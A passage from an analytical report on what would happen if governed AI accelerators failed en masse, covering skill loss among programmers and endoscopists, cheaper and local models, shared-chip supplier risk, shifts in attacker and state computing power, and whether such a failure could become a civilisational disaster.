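Refusing to work without AI is also different from being unable to. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and most could presumably still write code by hand, though more slowly. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. At that ratio, a day's work with AI would take two working weeks without it, so in a three-day failure it would be quicker to wait for the chips to come back. That case is extreme, since on average AI cut the time per task by 18 percent among programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4 percent among new recruits, and neither result is clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings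 are larger because the keenest users of AI stayed away from the trial.

### Doctors who lose an AI assistant

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether people lose skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

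*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The tool was then on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

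The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If it reflects a real loss of skill, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

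However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the statistical adjustments.

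The results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had it. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the patients were different. But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall persisted after adjustment for age and sex. However, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

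A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after giving it up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no lasting change in either direction once they stopped using it.

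*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one centre in Japan and also found that detection without AI did not decline. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that the group examined without AI had more than twice the rate of detected invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, in which case losing this particular tool might do no harm.

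The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian trial measured doctors' performance over the months after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the first few days of a mass throttling would be the most dangerous, and people used to AI might have recovered by the end of a thirty-day failure. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest loss, especially among the less experienced doctors. They were still learning their job during the two-year trial, which could have hidden a decline, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

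The evidence that AI erodes clinical skill is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The colonoscopy tools probably run on a processor beside the patient, so most would keep working if data centres failed. The colonoscopy studies matter mainly for what they suggest about other skilled jobs.

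Neither METR's trial nor the colonoscopy studies cover staffing cuts, which could remove a fallback much faster than fading skills would. The studies also followed people who had learned their jobs without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. The next generation may never learn to work without AI, and the Norwegian results give little reason to expect that using AI will teach them to.

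### Cheaper models and local copies

Falling costs could make a shortage of chips easier to survive. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from this research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents' worth of computing per question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

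Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of computing has fallen much more slowly than the price of AI, so most of the drop in AI's price must come from better models and software. The same task should therefore need far fewer chips each year. A hospital whose assistant needs only the abilities of an early-2025 model could switch to a small recent model, and a supplier that had lost half its chips could still serve it easily.

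The savings vary between tasks, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test but only about 3 on another. Roodman's figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, which may not represent the work that hospitals or banks give to AI.

Companies have also used the savings from efficiency to do more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This looks like a rebound effect, in which making something more efficient leads people to use more of it. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that rebound effects can amplify environmental harm as AI becomes part of infrastructure. Rebound effects could also increase reliance on AI. Efficiency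 still helps in an emergency, because operators can drop the least important work and run the rest on small models, though it helps least with tasks that only the largest models can do.

Open models, which anyone can download, could be an even better fallback. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the most capable models. The hypothetical bank described earlier would need 56 new employees to answer 225 extra questions an hour. Two local machines would be enough if each could answer one question every 30 seconds. Governance rules that covered only data-centre chips would not affect those machines.

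The bank would need to install and test the local model before the failure, because everyone else would be trying to buy the same hardware afterwards. Running coding agents for hours would take many more machines than answering short customer questions. A fault in a manufacturer's firmware might also affect its consumer chips.

### Several suppliers that use the same chips

Many companies try to protect themselves by using more than one AI supplier. This works well if the suppliers fail independently. Let *p* be the share of time that each supplier is down because of its own problems, *m* the number of suppliers, and *q* the share of time that a shared fault stops them all. The share of time with no working supplier is

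*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*^*m*.

Suppose each supplier is down 1 percent of the time, or 88 hours a year. If two suppliers shared no faults, both would be down at once for only 53 minutes a year. A shared fault that stopped both for 0.1 percent of the time would raise this to nearly 10 hours. Adding a third supplier would then cut the total by less than an hour, because the shared fault would stop that one too.

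In a common-mode failure, a single weakness makes several apparently separate services fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on. Two AI companies may have different models, owners and offices but run the same firmware on the same make of chip.

A customer can reduce the risk by choosing suppliers that use different chips. If a fault stopped only Nvidia's accelerators, a company that used both OpenAI and Google would probably keep one of them, whereas a company that used OpenAI and SpaceXAI might lose both. But a government rule could apply to every make of chip. To guard against that, the customer would also need a fallback outside the government's control, such as a local model, older software or trained staff.

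### When only governed accelerators stop

In the reference case, the loss is spread evenly, but a faulty rule would stop only the chips subject to it. Older accelerators, home computers and chips in countries outside the scheme would keep running. The world would lose less computing than if those had failed too, but the change in who had working chips could be more dangerous.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI can help cyber defenders find weaknesses and respond to attacks, while similar abilities help attackers. Some automated attacks may also spread before people have time to understand them. Suppose that defenders have 100 units of computing and attackers have 10. If each side lost half, the defenders would keep their ten-to-one advantage. But if 90 of the defenders' units were governed and none of the attackers' were, a fault in the rules that disabled every governed unit would leave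 each side with 10.

An attacker may need to find only one weakness, so the ratio between attackers' and defenders' computing power doesn't decide who wins. Many attackers rent chips from ordinary cloud companies and would lose them too, while firewalls and other conventional defences run on ordinary processors, which would still work. An hour's imbalance would probably matter little, but over thirty days attackers would know exactly when to strike and could keep finding new weaknesses while defenders struggled to fix them.

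Competition between states raises a similar problem. The United States has 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 and China about 10 percent. If a faulty American rule stopped every chip in the United States, China's share of the capacity still running would rise to about 36 percent. But a brief lead in working chips wouldn't let China catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, so in thirty days it could do only about as much computing as Colossus 2 does in two.

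A government whose chips suddenly stopped while a rival's kept working might suspect sabotage, and that suspicion could be more dangerous than the lost computing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that military rivals can mistake errors for deliberate actions, and that automation can leave them less time to check. A treaty that applied the same rules to both sides would reduce this danger because a bad update would hurt both, though countries and criminals outside the treaty would still gain an advantage.

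Governments could exempt some chips from the rules and reserve them for hospitals, cyber defence and repairing the other chips. But a large reserve would defeat the purpose of governing chips. Exempting just 5 percent of the reference fleet would leave 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, free of any limit. The owners of those chips could secretly train a very capable model. A safer reserve would consist of many small sites with slow connections between them. These sites could run trained models but would be hard to combine for a large training run.

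### Could it become a civilisational disaster?

As more of society comes to depend on AI, some people may fear that a mass throttling could end civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a useful way to test this fear, although they write about AI disasters in general. They don't estimate any probabilities, and their framework is conceptual, so it can show what an argument would need to prove but not how likely the disaster is. Applied to AI chips, the argument would have to establish that:

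1. A common-mode failure stops essential AI services in many places at once.
2. The disruption propagates to services that were not part of the original fault, such as electricity, communications and food distribution.
3. The damage feeds back on itself by making repairs harder.
4. Governments and companies can no longer coordinate well enough to contain it.
5. Humanity permanently loses something it cannot restore.

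A mass throttling is a common-mode failure, meaning that many chips fail at once from the same cause. The failure could plausibly spread to other systems too. If every AI chip in the United States stopped within seconds, for example, the Texas grid could lose more demand than its operator considers safe. But a regional blackout is very different from a worldwide collapse, and most power stations, telephone networks and food distributors can still operate without AI accelerators. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research by Buldyrev and colleagues showing that failures can cascade between connected networks in mathematical models, but caution that applying this to real infrastructure requires evidence of how the services depend on each other and what protects them.

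As reliance on AI grows, circular dependencies could become a serious problem. If chipmakers' engineers can no longer fix firmware without coding agents, and those agents run on the chips that have failed, the repair could take much longer. Repairs could also be delayed if a telephone company needs AI to restore its network while the engineers repairing the AI chips need telephones. Keeping a small reserve of unaffected chips and regularly practicing repairs without AI would break both dependencies.

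The argument for a permanent loss is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three possibilities: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. For disasters that begin with a catastrophe, the probability of reaching any of these is

probability of the catastrophe × probability of a permanent loss if it happens.

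A failure could be catastrophic and still leave the second probability very low. Even if every affected chip were permanently useless, people would still have their knowledge, most of their infrastructure and the factories that make chips. Failing to recover within a month or a year would not prove that recovery was impossible. The failure of AI chips alone does not explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

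Suppose AI's share of world spending rose tenfold, to 1.25 percent, and its services became almost impossible to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1. In the economic model used for the earlier cost estimates, losing half of those services would cut world output by about 20 percent while the failure lasted. A thirty-day failure would cause a severe recession, with a loss of 1.6 percent of a year's output, or roughly half the fall in the pandemic year of 2020. The model leaves out deaths from failed medical or emergency services, which could be the worst part of such an event, but even many deaths would not amount to a permanent collapse.

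People could also lose control permanently without a sudden failure. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might gradually hand over so many important functions to AI that they could no longer take them back. An organisation might keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off its AI, but be unable to do so because it had no other way to run its services. This is a particular problem for governed accelerators, which are partly meant to let authorities stop dangerous computing. If an accidental three-day stoppage would be intolerable, a government will hesitate to order a deliberate one, even with good reason to think an AI system is dangerous.
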